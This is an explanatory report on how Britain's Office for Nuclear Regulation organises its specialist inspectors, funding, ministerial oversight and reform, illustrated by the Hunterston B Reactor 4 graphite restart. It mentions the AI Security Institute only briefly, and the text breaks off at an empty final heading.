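# How Britain's nuclear regulator combines its own inspectors with contracted experts, compared with the AI Security Institute

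## What ONR regulates and why it needs technical experts

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a statutory corporation since April 2014, regulates nuclear safety and security in Great Britain. Parliament gave it five purposes: nuclear safety, ordinary health and safety on nuclear sites, security, the transport of radioactive material, and safeguards (the accounting and checks that keep civil nuclear material out of weapons). The map in ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) shows sites including operating power stations such as Sizewell B and Torness, the fuel and waste complex at Sellafield, several retired reactors, the submarine dockyard at Devonport, and the warhead establishments at Aldermaston and Burghfield.

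ONR's own specialist inspectors make its technical judgements, and ONR buys extra analysis and scarce skills from consultancies and technical institutes. Any state that oversees a dangerous technology must decide where its regulator's expertise should sit and how independent the regulator should be of ministers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced AI models. It is part of a government department and keeps most of its experts in-house.

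### The site licence

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a nuclear reactor on a site in Great Britain without a site licence. Fuel factories, spent fuel stores and several other kinds of plant also need one. ONR grants the licence to a named company for a defined site, and the company cannot transfer it. The licence has no expiry date, so it can last from construction to the end of the clean-up.

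The Act obliges ONR to attach to a licence whatever conditions it thinks necessary or desirable for safety. ONR has a standard set of 36, and its *Licence condition handbook* (2017) includes conditions on training, emergency arrangements, radiological protection and periodic review. The conditions bind the licensee and give ONR its everyday powers. ONR can approve an arrangement, and the licensee then needs further approval to change it. It can also set a hold point, a stage that work may not pass until ONR consents. In November 2024, for instance, ONR permitted the builders of Hinkley Point C to install the first reactor pressure vessel, which houses the core. It was the first such installation in Britain for more than 30 years, according to ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector’s annual report on Great Britain’s nuclear industry* (2025).

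ONR's work goes beyond using its formal powers. The Institute for Government, a think tank, describes its method as a mixture of licensing, inspection, enforcement and persuasion.

### Goals, and the safety case that answers them

Few of the 36 licence conditions tell a licensee what to build. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, separates prescriptive duties from goal-based ones. A prescriptive duty fixes the objective or the method, such as a numerical limit on radiation dose. A goal-based duty describes the result in general terms, usually with some test of reasonableness, and lets the dutyholder (a company or body with legal duties under nuclear law, most often the licensee) choose the means. British nuclear law has both kinds, but most licence conditions are goal-based, and so is the central duty to protect workers and the public. The UK government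 traces this to a principle in all its safety law that whoever creates a risk is responsible for managing it.

A dutyholder writes a safety case to show that it has met the goals. ONR's *Safety cases*, another guide for inspectors, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. Licence condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Conditions 14 and 15 cover how the licensee produces and periodically reviews its cases.

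In outline, the dutyholder searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, from a stuck valve to a flood, and estimates how likely each fault is and what it would do. From this it derives the safety functions the plant has to perform, such as cooling the fuel. It then argues that the equipment and staff can deliver those functions in normal running, in faults and in accidents, and works out the limits operators must stay within. For example, the dutyholder might claim that the reactor stays cool if the grid fails, argue that any one of several diesel generators can carry the load, and provide test records, reliability data and calculations of core temperature as evidence.

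At the early design stage, a safety case consists mostly of claims and intentions, and the dutyholder must add the supporting evidence before the plant operates. ONR also expects the dutyholder to point out where its case is weak, optimistic or uncertain.

### How safe is safe enough

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The industry usually expresses this test as a requirement that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test's meaning comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 coal-mining case quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. The owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may decline a safety measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". The owner must therefore adopt a measure even if the sacrifice somewhat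 outweighs the risk.

How much more is a matter of judgement. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance and that it has no formula of its own. Both regulators cite rules of thumb that HSE offered at the public inquiry into Sizewell B. Under these, costs may be up to about three times the benefit for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the multiple is about two if the risk is low and about ten if it is high.

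An example with invented figures shows what these multiples do. An operator is considering a backup cooling pump that costs £1 million. Its engineers put the chance of a certain accident at 1 in 10,000 a year, value the harm to the public at £200 million, and calculate that the pump would halve the chance. The pump then averts £10,000 of expected harm a year (£200 million × 0.00005), or £200,000 over the 20 years that the plant has left, ignoring any discounting of future years. On a plain comparison of costs and benefits the operator would leave the pump out, because it costs five times what it saves. Under ALARP the answer depends on how high the risk to the public already is:

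| Risk to the public | Multiple | Most the operator must spend | £1 million pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | £400,000 | May refuse |
| High | 10 | £2 million | Must fit |

Now suppose a specialist finds a failure the engineers had overlooked, and the true chance of the accident is 3 in 10,000. The benefit triples to £600,000. Even at a multiple of two, the ceiling is now £1.2 million, so the operator has to buy the pump.

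ONR would not accept a calculation like this as a complete argument. It treats the test as mainly qualitative and sums it up in two questions: what more could the dutyholder do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do it? A dutyholder cannot cite a lack of money as a defence or use a cost-benefit calculation to excuse poor engineering.

The test itself is in dispute. In 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording" (Nail, 2025). In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent review led by the economist John Fingleton, made the same complaint. In its reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to finalise the changes before the end of 2026. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, judged in September 2026 that only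 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had made significant progress, and that some clarifications of how the sector should define risk were over 90 days late (Wangmo, 2026).

### Assessing a reactor before it has a site

ONR can do much of its scrutiny of a new type of reactor before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. It does this through the Generic Design Assessment (GDA), a voluntary process it runs with the environmental regulators for England and Wales. The company requesting the assessment pays for it. Step 1 sets the scope and timetable. In step 2, the regulators assess whether the design and its safety and security cases are fundamentally adequate. Step 3 is the detailed assessment, and ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation if the design passes. The conclusions generally remain valid for ten years.

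A company may stop after step 2 and receive a statement of ONR's findings so far, including the issues still open. ONR must still do an equivalent of step 3 before it permits any construction that matters to nuclear safety. A company may also skip GDA and have ONR review the design during licensing, which ONR rates as a very high risk to the project. ONR will not accept an application with no design review at all.

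GDA work arrives unevenly. According to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), during the year to March 2026 ONR was in step 3 with Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor and finished step 2 on two others, from GE Vernova Hitachi and Holtec. It was also in early talks with the American company TerraPower about a design called Natrium. The first three use water as coolant and Natrium uses liquid sodium, so ONR's need for people who understand sodium depends heavily on TerraPower's decisions. ONR has agreements with the American and Canadian regulators that let it take account of their assessments, though it must still satisfy itself that a design meets British requirements.

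### Judging an argument

An inspector who receives a safety case has to decide whether its argument holds, whereas one who enforces a prescriptive rule can compare a reading with a limit. The inspector must judge whether the list of faults is complete, whether the computer model behind the temperature calculation applies to the fuel in question, and whether there is some further measure, perhaps a cheaper pump, that the dutyholder never considered. The last question is the most demanding because the answer won't be in the document, so the inspector has to know the engineering independently.

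ONR does have aids that narrow the task. The most important is relevant good practice, the established controls that normally bring a familiar risk down to ALARP. It ranges from approved codes of practice, which carry special legal weight, through published guidance and industry standards to unwritten custom. A dutyholder that follows it can often avoid a detailed analysis. But ONR says that good practice has no basis in legislation, that a dutyholder may reach the same level of safety another way, and that for novel plant it is usually only a starting point. ONR also has nine numerical targets for risk, which inspectors use to decide where to concentrate. Meeting all nine does not establish that a dutyholder has complied, because there may still be an affordable improvement that it ought to make.

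Critics think these aids have become rules. In its March 2026 response, the UK government complained of inflated guidance, of safety cases that consultancies write "to tick boxes for regulators", and of a public dose target of 0.02 millisieverts when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 a year from all sources. It wants short, practical safety cases, and guidance that inspectors use flexibly. ONR is rewriting its Safety Assessment Principles, the standards against which inspectors judge a case, and planned to publish them in December 2026. The barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, in *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), doubt that cases can become much shorter, since they must still contain enough technical detail to satisfy ONR. If the reforms succeed, inspectors will have shorter cases and fewer fixed reference points, and will have to rely more on their own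 knowledge.

What they need to know is too much for one person. The main disciplines are:

- fault studies: how the plant behaves when something fails, and whether its protection copes
- probabilistic safety analysis: how often combinations of failures would end in an accident
- severe accident analysis: how a core melts, and what then holds the radioactivity in
- fuel and core design: how the fuel behaves and how operators control the chain reaction
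- structural integrity: whether vessels and pipes could crack or burst
- civil engineering: foundations, containment buildings and other structures
- external hazards: earthquakes, floods, extreme weather and aircraft crashes
- control and instrumentation: the sensors, electronics and software that run the reactor and shut it down
- mechanical and electrical engineering: pumps, valves, cranes and power supplies
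- radiation protection: the doses that workers and the public receive
- human factors: whether operators can really do what the safety case assumes
- security, including the security of computer systems

### Three places to keep experts

A regulator with such broad and uneven needs can get expert help in three ways. It can employ the experts itself, as France's regulator has done on a much larger scale since January 2025, when a law merged the safety authority with the institute that used to advise it. It can use a technical support organisation (TSO), a standing expert body that supplies a nuclear regulator with analysis and research, such as Germany's GRS. Or it can hire contractors job by job, as ONR does to supplement its inspectors.

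A regulator that buys expertise still needs enough of its own to specify the work, judge its quality and use it. An organisation that can do this is called an intelligent customer. ONR expects much the same of dutyholders, who must have the technical capability to understand and act on safety case work that others produce for them, and must set its scope and oversee the suppliers. The same reasoning applies to ONR when it pays a consultancy for confirmatory analysis, the independent calculations that check a dutyholder's results. An inspector who could not have spotted the overlooked failure in the pump example would also struggle to tell whether the consultancy had overlooked it.

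## ONR's legal independence, its sponsor departments and its funding

An inspector's technical judgement has little effect if a minister can overrule it or a licensee can refuse to pay for it. The *Energy Act 2013*, which created ONR in its present form, sets out who may direct ONR, who appoints its leaders and who takes its decisions. The Act leaves government departments to agree which of them sponsors ONR, and in August 2026 that role moved to the ministry that promotes nuclear power.

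### From a division of HSE to a public corporation

Britain's nuclear inspectors worked in HSE's Nuclear Directorate until 1 April 2011, when HSE turned the directorate into an internal agency named the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The agency had no separate legal existence, so HSE still employed its staff and held its property. The *Energy Act 2013* then created a corporation with the same name and let ministers transfer people, property and liabilities to it from HSE. The Act's rules on board membership took effect on 10 March 2014, and the corporation took over from the agency on 1 April 2014.

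Recruitment was one of the main reasons for the change. HSE's inspectors were on civil service pay, and HSE struggled to attract experienced nuclear engineers, whom the industry could pay more, just as energy companies were planning new reactors. A separate corporation could set its own pay and expand with funding from the industry. Ministers also wanted a single regulator for safety, security, safeguards and transport.

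ONR now appoints its own employees and sets their terms and pay, but it follows Cabinet Office guidance on senior pay, and a minister must agree the chief executive's pay. Employees are not civil servants, although they can join the civil service pension scheme. Median pay in 2025/26 was £87,184, according to ONR's accounts. Even with this control over pay, ONR still lists a skills shortage across the sector among its challenges.

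ONR is not legally a servant or agent of the Crown, whereas AISI is part of a department. ONR owns its own property and has to buy commercial insurance, including professional indemnity cover. Its main duty is to do whatever it considers appropriate for its five purposes. It remains close to HSE, which may appoint one member of ONR's board. ONR still occupies part of HSE's site in Bootle, and it paid HSE £1.3 million for services there in 2025/26.

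### What ministers may direct

The Act gives its powers to "the Secretary of State", a title that several cabinet ministers hold, and does not name a department. Section 92, in the part of the Act headed *Nuclear Regulation*, contains three powers to direct ONR:

| Direction | What it can do | Can it decide a particular case? | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Tell ONR how to perform its functions, or modify a function, but not add a new one | No | Minister lays a copy before Parliament |
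| National security | Modify a function or add one | No | Minister lays a copy before Parliament |
| Exceptional national security | Tell ONR what to do in one case, for nuclear security purposes only | Yes | A copy or, if that would harm national security, a memorandum with the date |

Ministers' general power to direct ONR is broad. The official *Energy Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) give two examples: a minister might tell ONR to review its site licence conditions or to investigate how effective security is at nuclear sites. But a minister cannot use this power to make ONR license a particular reactor, accept a particular safety case or withdraw an enforcement notice. According to the notes, this is because ONR is an independent regulator and ministers should not be able to overrule its expertise in individual cases.

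The exception for security is also based on expertise. If the government had intelligence about an attack on a particular site, a minister could direct ONR's decision about that site, because the government may know more about the threat than the inspectors do.

A general direction could be hard to distinguish from one about a particular case. If only one company wanted approval for a sodium-cooled reactor, a minister's direction on how ONR should assess all such reactors would be general in form but would settle much of that company's case. Section 92 has no test for this, so a court might have to decide. The direction would at least be public, since Parliament would receive it.

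Ministers must report to Parliament each year on how they have used their powers over ONR. ONR's list of the instruments it has received from government, in *Other agreements*, includes no directions under section 92. Its two entries are a 2024 notice about protecting sensitive nuclear information and a 2014 agreement for ONR to perform some functions for the Work and Pensions Secretary.

A minister who dislikes ONR's approach can influence it in less conspicuous ways. ONR must prepare an annual plan and a strategy, which it reviews at least every five years. The Secretary of State may change either document before approving it, after consulting ONR, and ONR must then follow the strategy. Ministers also make the regulations on nuclear safety and security, and ONR needs their consent to issue security guidance that touches on national security policy. ONR has more control over approved codes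 of practice, because it drafts them and a minister may amend a draft only with its agreement.

### Who appoints and who decides

ONR's board has up to 11 members. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and up to five other non-executives, and HSE may appoint one more or let the Secretary of State do so. The rest are executives, including the chief executive and the chief nuclear inspector, whom ONR appoints with the Secretary of State's approval. One person may hold both posts, as Mike Finnerty has since July 2025.

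A minister can dismiss a non-executive only on grounds listed in the Act, such as bankruptcy, a criminal conviction, long absence, a damaging conflict of interest or misbehaviour. Disagreement with government policy is not one of them. But the minister sets the terms of appointment and can choose someone else when a term ends.

The Act reserves decisions in particular regulatory cases for ONR's staff, health and safety inspectors, and committees made up entirely of them, so the board does not decide cases. ONR's governance rules give this authority to the chief nuclear inspector, who delegates it to suitably qualified colleagues. A minister could therefore appoint a chair who wanted reactors built, but that chair could not grant a licence. A company that objects to an enforcement notice appeals to an employment tribunal, not to the board or a minister. In England and Wales, ONR and its inspectors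 can start a prosecution without anyone else's consent.

The same rule prevents contractors from making decisions, so a consultancy may do calculations for ONR but cannot approve the safety case. Two provisions in the Act loosen the rule. "Staff" includes people seconded from other employers, and section 95 allows ONR to arrange for another body or person to perform any of its functions if the Secretary of State considers that appropriate.

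### Where the money comes from

ONR charges companies for regulating them. It calculates the bills from staff time records to recover its full costs. Ministers decide through regulations which work it may charge for and how. Since April 2022, for example, ONR has been able to charge for most of its safeguards work.

ONR's income in 2025/26 came from these sources:

| Source | £ million |
|---|---|
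| Licensing and regulating nuclear installations | 58.0 |
| Generic Design Assessment | 18.1 |
| Civil nuclear security | 14.2 |
| Safeguards | 7.1 |
| Transport of radioactive material | 1.1 |
| Work on advanced nuclear technologies, charged to the energy department | 0.8 |
| Main grant from the sponsor department | 3.5 |
| Other grants, fees and income | 2.7 |
| Total | 105.5 |

The nuclear industry paid £98.5 million of this, or 93%. The main grant covers work that ONR cannot charge to industry, such as fire safety and some transport inspection. Grant funding from the sponsor makes up about 4.65% of the 2026/27 budget.

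Prosecutions are another exception. ONR can charge a licensee for inspections but not for prosecutions, so it depends most on its sponsor's money for the most severe action it can take against a company. A separate ring-fenced grant from the sponsor pays for the lawyers, and for staff time once ONR has decided to prosecute. The grant came to only £245,000 in 2025/26. If ONR wins, any costs the court awards go back to the sponsor.

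### Dependence on the companies it regulates

Two customers paid ONR £33.5 million and £22.4 million in 2025/26, together 56% of its fee income. A consultancy that relied this heavily on two clients would hesitate to upset either. ONR withholds the customers' names, citing commercial confidentiality.

ONR is in a stronger position than a consultancy because licensees are legally required to pay it and cannot choose a different nuclear regulator, whereas a company that dislikes its auditor can hire another. ONR also charges for its inspectors' hours whether they accept or reject a safety case.

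Late payment could still leave ONR short of cash. It had £7.8 million at the end of March 2026, enough for about four weeks' spending. Its largest customer pays it roughly £2.8 million a month, so if that customer stopped paying for three months, the missing £8.4 million would exceed that balance. ONR rates the risk of bad debts as low, since it recovers most of its income under legislation or from government departments. It can also borrow, up to a limit that the Act set at £35 million, but only with the Secretary of State's consent, so it would have to turn to ministers if a licensee caused a cash crisis.

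Companies may stop design assessments, which brought in about 17% of ONR's income in 2025/26. If one does, ONR loses the fees but still has to pay its inspectors, and staff costs make up nearly three-quarters of its spending. ONR therefore has a financial reason to want assessments to continue.

This gives it little reason to be lenient. Charging by the hour is more likely to encourage too much scrutiny, since a longer assessment brings in more fees. ONR makes no profit from the extra hours, but they keep its staff employed. This incentive would fit the government's complaint about excessive paperwork, but that does not prove hourly charging is the cause.

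Funding ONR from general taxation would remove this incentive, but it would give ministers far more power over the budget. At present, a government that wanted to punish ONR for an unwelcome decision could withhold only a small part of its income. On balance, the charges protect ONR's independence more than they threaten it, as long as ministers do not change the fee rules to suit a particular company.

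ONR's main concern about the funding system is that it may not raise enough money for future investment. ONR lists this as a strategic risk, though it thinks the risk fell during 2025/26. It has begun reviewing its funding in response to the Fingleton taskforce's report, the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025.

### Why the welfare ministry was the sponsor

A sponsor department is the ministry that answers to Parliament for a public body and pays any grant, but does not run its daily work. From 2014 until July 2026, ONR's sponsor was the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). DWP also sponsors HSE, so ONR stayed with the same ministry when it left HSE. Another merit was that DWP had no responsibility for civil or defence nuclear policy.

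That mattered because the UK is a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty. Article 8 requires each country to give its nuclear regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. It also calls for an effective separation between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

Japan had no such separation before the 2011 Fukushima accident. Its nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The parliament's inquiry concluded that the regulators had not been independent of the ministry or the operators.

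DWP never had sole control of ONR. According to the UK government's report to Parliament for 2018/19, the energy ministry of the day could already issue general directions and exceptional security directions, and it appointed the board member responsible for security. The two departments shared other decisions, including the choice of chair and chief inspector and the approval of the strategy and annual plan, but DWP had the final say on them, according to the government's report for 2020/21. Officials from DWP, the energy department and the Ministry of Defence also met ONR every quarter to review its finances, plans and risks.

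### The move to the energy department

On 2 July 2026 the government announced that sponsorship of ONR would pass from DWP to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), and the change took effect on 1 August. DESNZ now administers the grant and makes board-level appointments, as ONR explains in *Working with government*. No policy functions moved because DWP held none. DWP had lent ONR £2 million of working capital in 2018-19, repayable only after an event such as a change of sponsor, so DWP, DESNZ and ONR had to negotiate what would happen to the loan.

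The practical argument for the move is that it ends a complicated division of responsibilities between DESNZ and DWP. DESNZ already held the powers of direction and knew the industry, while DWP had the final say on appointments and strategy for a regulator outside its field. One energy minister can now answer to Parliament for both sets of responsibilities. DESNZ is also carrying out the Review's reforms, many of which change ONR.

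The objection is that DESNZ wants more nuclear power stations. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reports that the government plans to quadruple nuclear output to 24 gigawatts by 2050. DESNZ also sponsors the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that owns Sellafield. The department therefore has an interest in how quickly ONR approves reactors and in what ONR demands of Sellafield, one of the largest sites it regulates. If the ring-fenced grant for prosecutions also moves to DESNZ, the department will fund any case that ONR brings against Sellafield.

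ONR replies in *New administrative sponsorship change for ONR* (2026) that the change is administrative, and that it remains an independent public corporation with the same statutory basis, legal powers and way of working. The Convention's wording partly supports this, since it requires the separation of functions and does not mention sponsorship. The comparison with Japan is also imperfect, because the Japanese agency was part of its ministry, while ONR is a separate corporation with its own staff and income.

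This reply is convincing for individual decisions, which the Act protects whoever the sponsor is, but weaker on appointments and strategy. Without interfering in a licence application, a department that wanted an accommodating regulator could choose a chair who shared its priorities, refuse to approve a demanding chief inspector, or rewrite the strategy. DWP, which had no reactors to promote, could once have prevented this. That check was never in the Act, so ministers could remove it without asking Parliament to change the law. The practical effect will become clearer when DESNZ next fills one of the senior posts or approves a strategy.

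A planned change to ONR's legal duties may matter more than the change of sponsor. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government will legislate to give ONR a secondary mandate to support growth, energy and national security through the nuclear sector. Supporting the industry's expansion would then be part of ONR's own job, whereas a sponsor can only put pressure on ONR from outside.

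The word "secondary" implies that safety comes first when it conflicts with growth. But most decisions under the ALARP test are about whether one more pump or barrier is worth its cost, rather than a plain choice between safety and growth, and a duty to support growth could tip a close judgement against the addition. Supporters can answer that ALARP already takes cost into account and that a regulator ought to care about needless delay. ONR already says it needs to "adapt and evolve to support the government's growth agenda". How much the mandate changes will depend on the wording of the legislation, especially whether it explicitly puts safety first.

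### A lead regulator and a commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025 examined all the bodies that a nuclear project must satisfy, including ONR. In its interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) acknowledged Britain's strong safety record and well-respected regulatory system, but argued that regulation had become so complex and bureaucratic that it caused long delays and high costs, often for marginal benefit. Duplication was part of the problem. A developer might deal with ONR on safety and the Environment Agency on discharges, and both might ask overlapping questions about the same equipment.

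The final report proposed that one existing regulator first take the lead and coordinate the others, and that a new Commission for Nuclear Regulation later bring together decisions that several bodies now make separately. The government accepted all 47 of the Review's recommendations in March 2026, and ONR welcomed the government's response.

In the first stage, now under way, ONR is the interim lead regulator for nuclear fission, as it explains in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). It convened a Lead Nuclear Regulator Group in early 2026, and the six regulatory bodies involved agreed terms of reference and chose priority projects. ONR cannot take over the other regulators' statutory decisions without new legislation, so the arrangement depends on their cooperation. In September, ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers what they had changed or planned to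 change to speed up licensing, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

The Commission needs an Act of Parliament, and in September 2026 ONR still described it as a long-term solution. DESNZ expects to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*, and Bradstock gave the same date in November. That date looks ambitious, given how many of the recommendations were behind schedule in September.

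The government has also committed to merging the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, part of the Ministry of Defence, into ONR. This would strengthen the separation that the change of sponsor weakened, because it would move the regulator out of the ministry whose submarines and warheads it oversees.

ONR is taking on the lead role after an unsettled year. Its chief executive and finance director both left during 2025/26, and the new finance director is on a one-year secondment from the Department for Education. The government's internal auditors gave only "limited" assurance on ONR's governance, risk management and internal controls. They found processes that ONR had not properly formalised or applied consistently, as well as gaps in capability. ONR's own assurance team, which examined regulatory work, found nothing significant that undermined confidence in ONR's decisions. The weaknesses were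 therefore in ONR's internal management, which will come under more strain as ONR coordinates five other bodies.

The bill for the Commission will have to settle again much of what Parliament settled in 2013. The ban on directions in particular cases applies to directions given to ONR, so if licensing decisions move to a new body, they will lose that protection unless the new law repeats it. The rule that staff and inspectors decide cases raises a similar issue. If a commission's appointed members voted on licences, people chosen by ministers would make the final decision, and the specialists who had assessed the safety case would advise them.

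## How ONR's specialist inspectors reach a decision

The Energy Act leaves decisions in particular cases to ONR's staff and inspectors. ONR employed an average of 658 full-time equivalents in 2025/26, ten fewer than the year before. The staff table in ONR's accounts does not separate inspectors from support staff, but pay gives a rough idea of the mix. Median total remuneration was £87,184, and a quarter of employees received at least £107,842. ONR describes its technical regulatory jobs as higher-paid, so people in those jobs probably make up half the workforce or more.

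### Site inspectors and specialists

A site inspector deals with one licensee over a long period. For example, the site inspector for Rolls-Royce Submarines has stayed in contact with the company about its delayed application for a revised licence at Raynesway in Derby, and advises it on how to make the application comply with the law. A specialist inspector assesses safety cases in one discipline, such as civil engineering or fault studies, wherever ONR needs that knowledge. When a decision involves several disciplines, a project inspector collects the specialists' conclusions.

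At the end of March 2026 ONR had four regulatory directorates. Three covered operating facilities, new reactors, and Sellafield together with decommissioning, fuel and waste. The fourth, the Technical Directorate, oversees the planning that matches specialists to the work. Sharing specialists suits ONR's uneven workload, because they can move from a new design to an ageing power station when demand shifts, but teams also compete for the same few people. The directorate rewrote its planning process for 2026/27, partly to give the teams that carry out the work more control over the staff they use.

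### Training, competence and legal powers

ONR recruits qualified engineers and scientists, and also trains its own through nuclear engineering degree apprenticeships. It runs a development programme for inspectors, and its internal academy provides courses for all staff. In 2025/26 employees used 277 different courses, and 95% of employees attended at least one course with an instructor. Of those who attended, 89% agreed that the courses taught knowledge and skills they would use. This figure measures satisfaction, and ONR has published less about whether training improves the assessment of safety cases. ONR's chief nuclear inspector says inspectors of every discipline have also had extra training in ordinary health and safety, because construction and demolition now make up more of the industry's work.

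ONR judges its inspectors against a competence framework, which it revised during the year, and has added a process for assessing technical competence. Eligible staff can earn more as they demonstrate greater competence, and ONR runs retention schemes for people with rare skills. Turnover in 2025/26 was 6.1%, or about 40 people, mostly through retirement and resignation. ONR said the departures caused no concern about capacity.

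An inspector needs legal authority over a licensee as well as competence. Under the Energy Act, ONR appoints each inspector in writing and specifies which powers that person may use. These can include entering a site, taking samples, copying records and requiring people to answer questions. An inspector may also issue an improvement notice, which orders a company to put right a breach of the law, or a prohibition notice, which stops a dangerous activity.

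### A reactor with a cracked core

The restart of Reactor 4 at Hunterston B, a power station on the west coast of Scotland, shows how specialists use this authority. Reactor 4 was an advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), a British design cooled by carbon dioxide. An AGR's core is a stack of graphite bricks with vertical channels for the fuel and the control rods. Radiation and hot gas make the bricks shrink, lose weight and eventually crack, and the operator cannot replace them. If too many bricks crack, the channels may distort, especially in an earthquake. The control rods, which shut the reactor down, might then fail to enter, or the fuel might jam or overheat.

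Slots called keyways hold the bricks in position, and late in a reactor's life cracks start at their roots. EDF, the licensee, first found such a crack in Reactor 4 in August 2014. In March 2018 it shut down the neighbouring Reactor 3, which had been used slightly more, to inspect the core. Beforehand, EDF told ONR how many cracks it expected and what it would do if it found more. It would need a new safety case if more than 13 bricks had newly cracked.

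EDF found 25 cracked bricks. Cracks had started at the keyways of 14 bricks and, as they opened, had cracked 11 others. EDF's predictions had not included this effect. Some bricks also looked likely to break into three or more pieces, and fragments of graphite had come loose. EDF kept Reactor 3 shut after consulting ONR.

Reactor 4 was in better condition when EDF inspected it that October. EDF looked at 34 fuel channels and found 36 bricks with full-height cracks. From these it estimated, at 99.9% confidence, that the whole core contained 319 cracked bricks, compared with 505 in Reactor 3. The existing safety case allowed 350, so Reactor 4 was still within its limit but would soon exceed it.

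### What EDF submitted

EDF asked for permission to run Reactor 4 for about four months, until its core reached 16.025 terawatt-days, a measure of the total heat it had produced. It applied under licence condition 22, which covers modifications to existing plant, because the restart depended on changing the limits in the safety case:

| | Existing case | New case |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked bricks allowed during operation | 350 | 700 |
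| Of these, bricks with two or more full-height cracks | 180 | 200 |
| Of these, bricks with more than two full-height cracks | Not covered | 100 |
| Cracked bricks in the core that EDF had analysed as tolerable | 700 | 1,331 |

The gap between the number allowed and the number analysed is a safety margin. EDF did not expect 1,331 bricks to crack in four months, but it wanted to show that the control rods would still enter the core even if its forecast was badly wrong.

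EDF made two main claims in the case. The first was that damage to the core would not prevent shutdown, fuel movement or cooling. The second was that EDF had taken every reasonably practicable measure to reduce the risk, and that keeping the reactor shut was not reasonably practicable. It supported them with eight arguments drawing on inspections, computer forecasts and tests of the control rods.

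One important argument depended little on the forecasts from EDF's computer model. Reactor 3's core, which EDF had examined closely, had already reached 16.185 terawatt-days, and Reactor 4's core would have had less use than that even at the end of its run.

### Choosing what to examine

ONR's inspectors examine a sample of each safety case, concentrating on the parts that matter most to safety or that contain something new. The dutyholder remains responsible for the whole case. Sampling makes a large submission manageable, but an error may lie in a part that nobody at ONR examined.

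ONR also concentrates its effort on particular sites by giving each site a level of regulatory attention: routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. In 2025/26 it moved Hartlepool power station to the highest level after reportable events and other indicators worsened during a long shutdown of both reactors. That year it also returned Devonport dockyard to routine attention because of sustained improvements in safety.

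ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019) is the graphite inspector's report on Hunterston. The inspector concentrated on what EDF had changed since the last approved safety case, mainly the higher limits, new forecasts of cracking, the treatment of broken bricks and debris, and a revised earthquake analysis. The inspector left out three earlier additions to the old case because ONR had never approved them and the new case made them unnecessary.

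Other specialists handled some questions. EDF had lowered its estimate of how much shaking an earthquake would pass to the core, so a civil engineering inspector assessed that change. A fault studies inspector considered the effects of blocked coolant or jammed fuel.

### The standards for a judgement

ONR's Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) give inspectors a framework for making consistent judgements, according to ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026). They cover subjects from siting and fault analysis to radiation protection. In ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), the chapter on engineering and design alone takes up more than 30 pages. Technical assessment guides (TAGs) explain how to apply the principles in particular fields.

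The graphite inspector used a guide on graphite reactor cores that ONR had updated in July 2018. But only Britain has AGRs, so the inspector had few or no outside standards for how an ageing core should behave, and little relevant good practice to compare with EDF's case. The inspector therefore gave more weight to the evidence from Reactor 3, the structure of EDF's argument and independent advice.

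### Questions back to EDF

Much of the questioning took place before EDF submitted its case. The graphite inspector and a colleague attended the March 2018 inspection, and EDF then reported its progress at regular meetings with ONR. ONR told EDF that any case for restarting would have to deal with the loose graphite. The inspector had also warned EDF that it could not raise the limit on cracked bricks without better modelling of how graphite parts would break during an earthquake, and EDF improved the modelling before it applied.

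Early questions save time, because a company can fix a weakness before it has built a case around it. They also make it harder to tell the company's own view of what is safe from its view of what ONR wants. In this case the inspector had identified a specific gap in the analysis and left EDF to decide how to fill it.

### The specialist's report

The graphite inspector accepted EDF's forecast of cracking for the four months, although some of EDF's earlier predictions had been inaccurate. The close inspection of Reactor 3 was an important reason. The inspector also found that, even with cracking up to the proposed limits, the control rods would still enter the core in normal operation and in a once-in-10,000-years earthquake.

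The inspector was more cautious about loose graphite. EDF argued that debris was unlikely to block the coolant at the bottom of a fuel channel. The inspector agreed but thought that nobody could estimate the probability reliably, and so recommended that the fault studies specialist assume a frequency of once in 10,000 years and treat the blockage as a design basis event, one that the plant's protection must be able to handle. The case then did not have to rest on an uncertain claim that the blockage would hardly ever happen.

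The inspector accepted some approximate methods for this short run but wanted EDF to plan a more accurate treatment of badly broken bricks. EDF would also need stronger arguments about debris before it asked for more time. The report concluded that the inspector "would not object" to four months of operation, which was a recommendation to colleagues and covered only the graphite.

### From recommendation to permission

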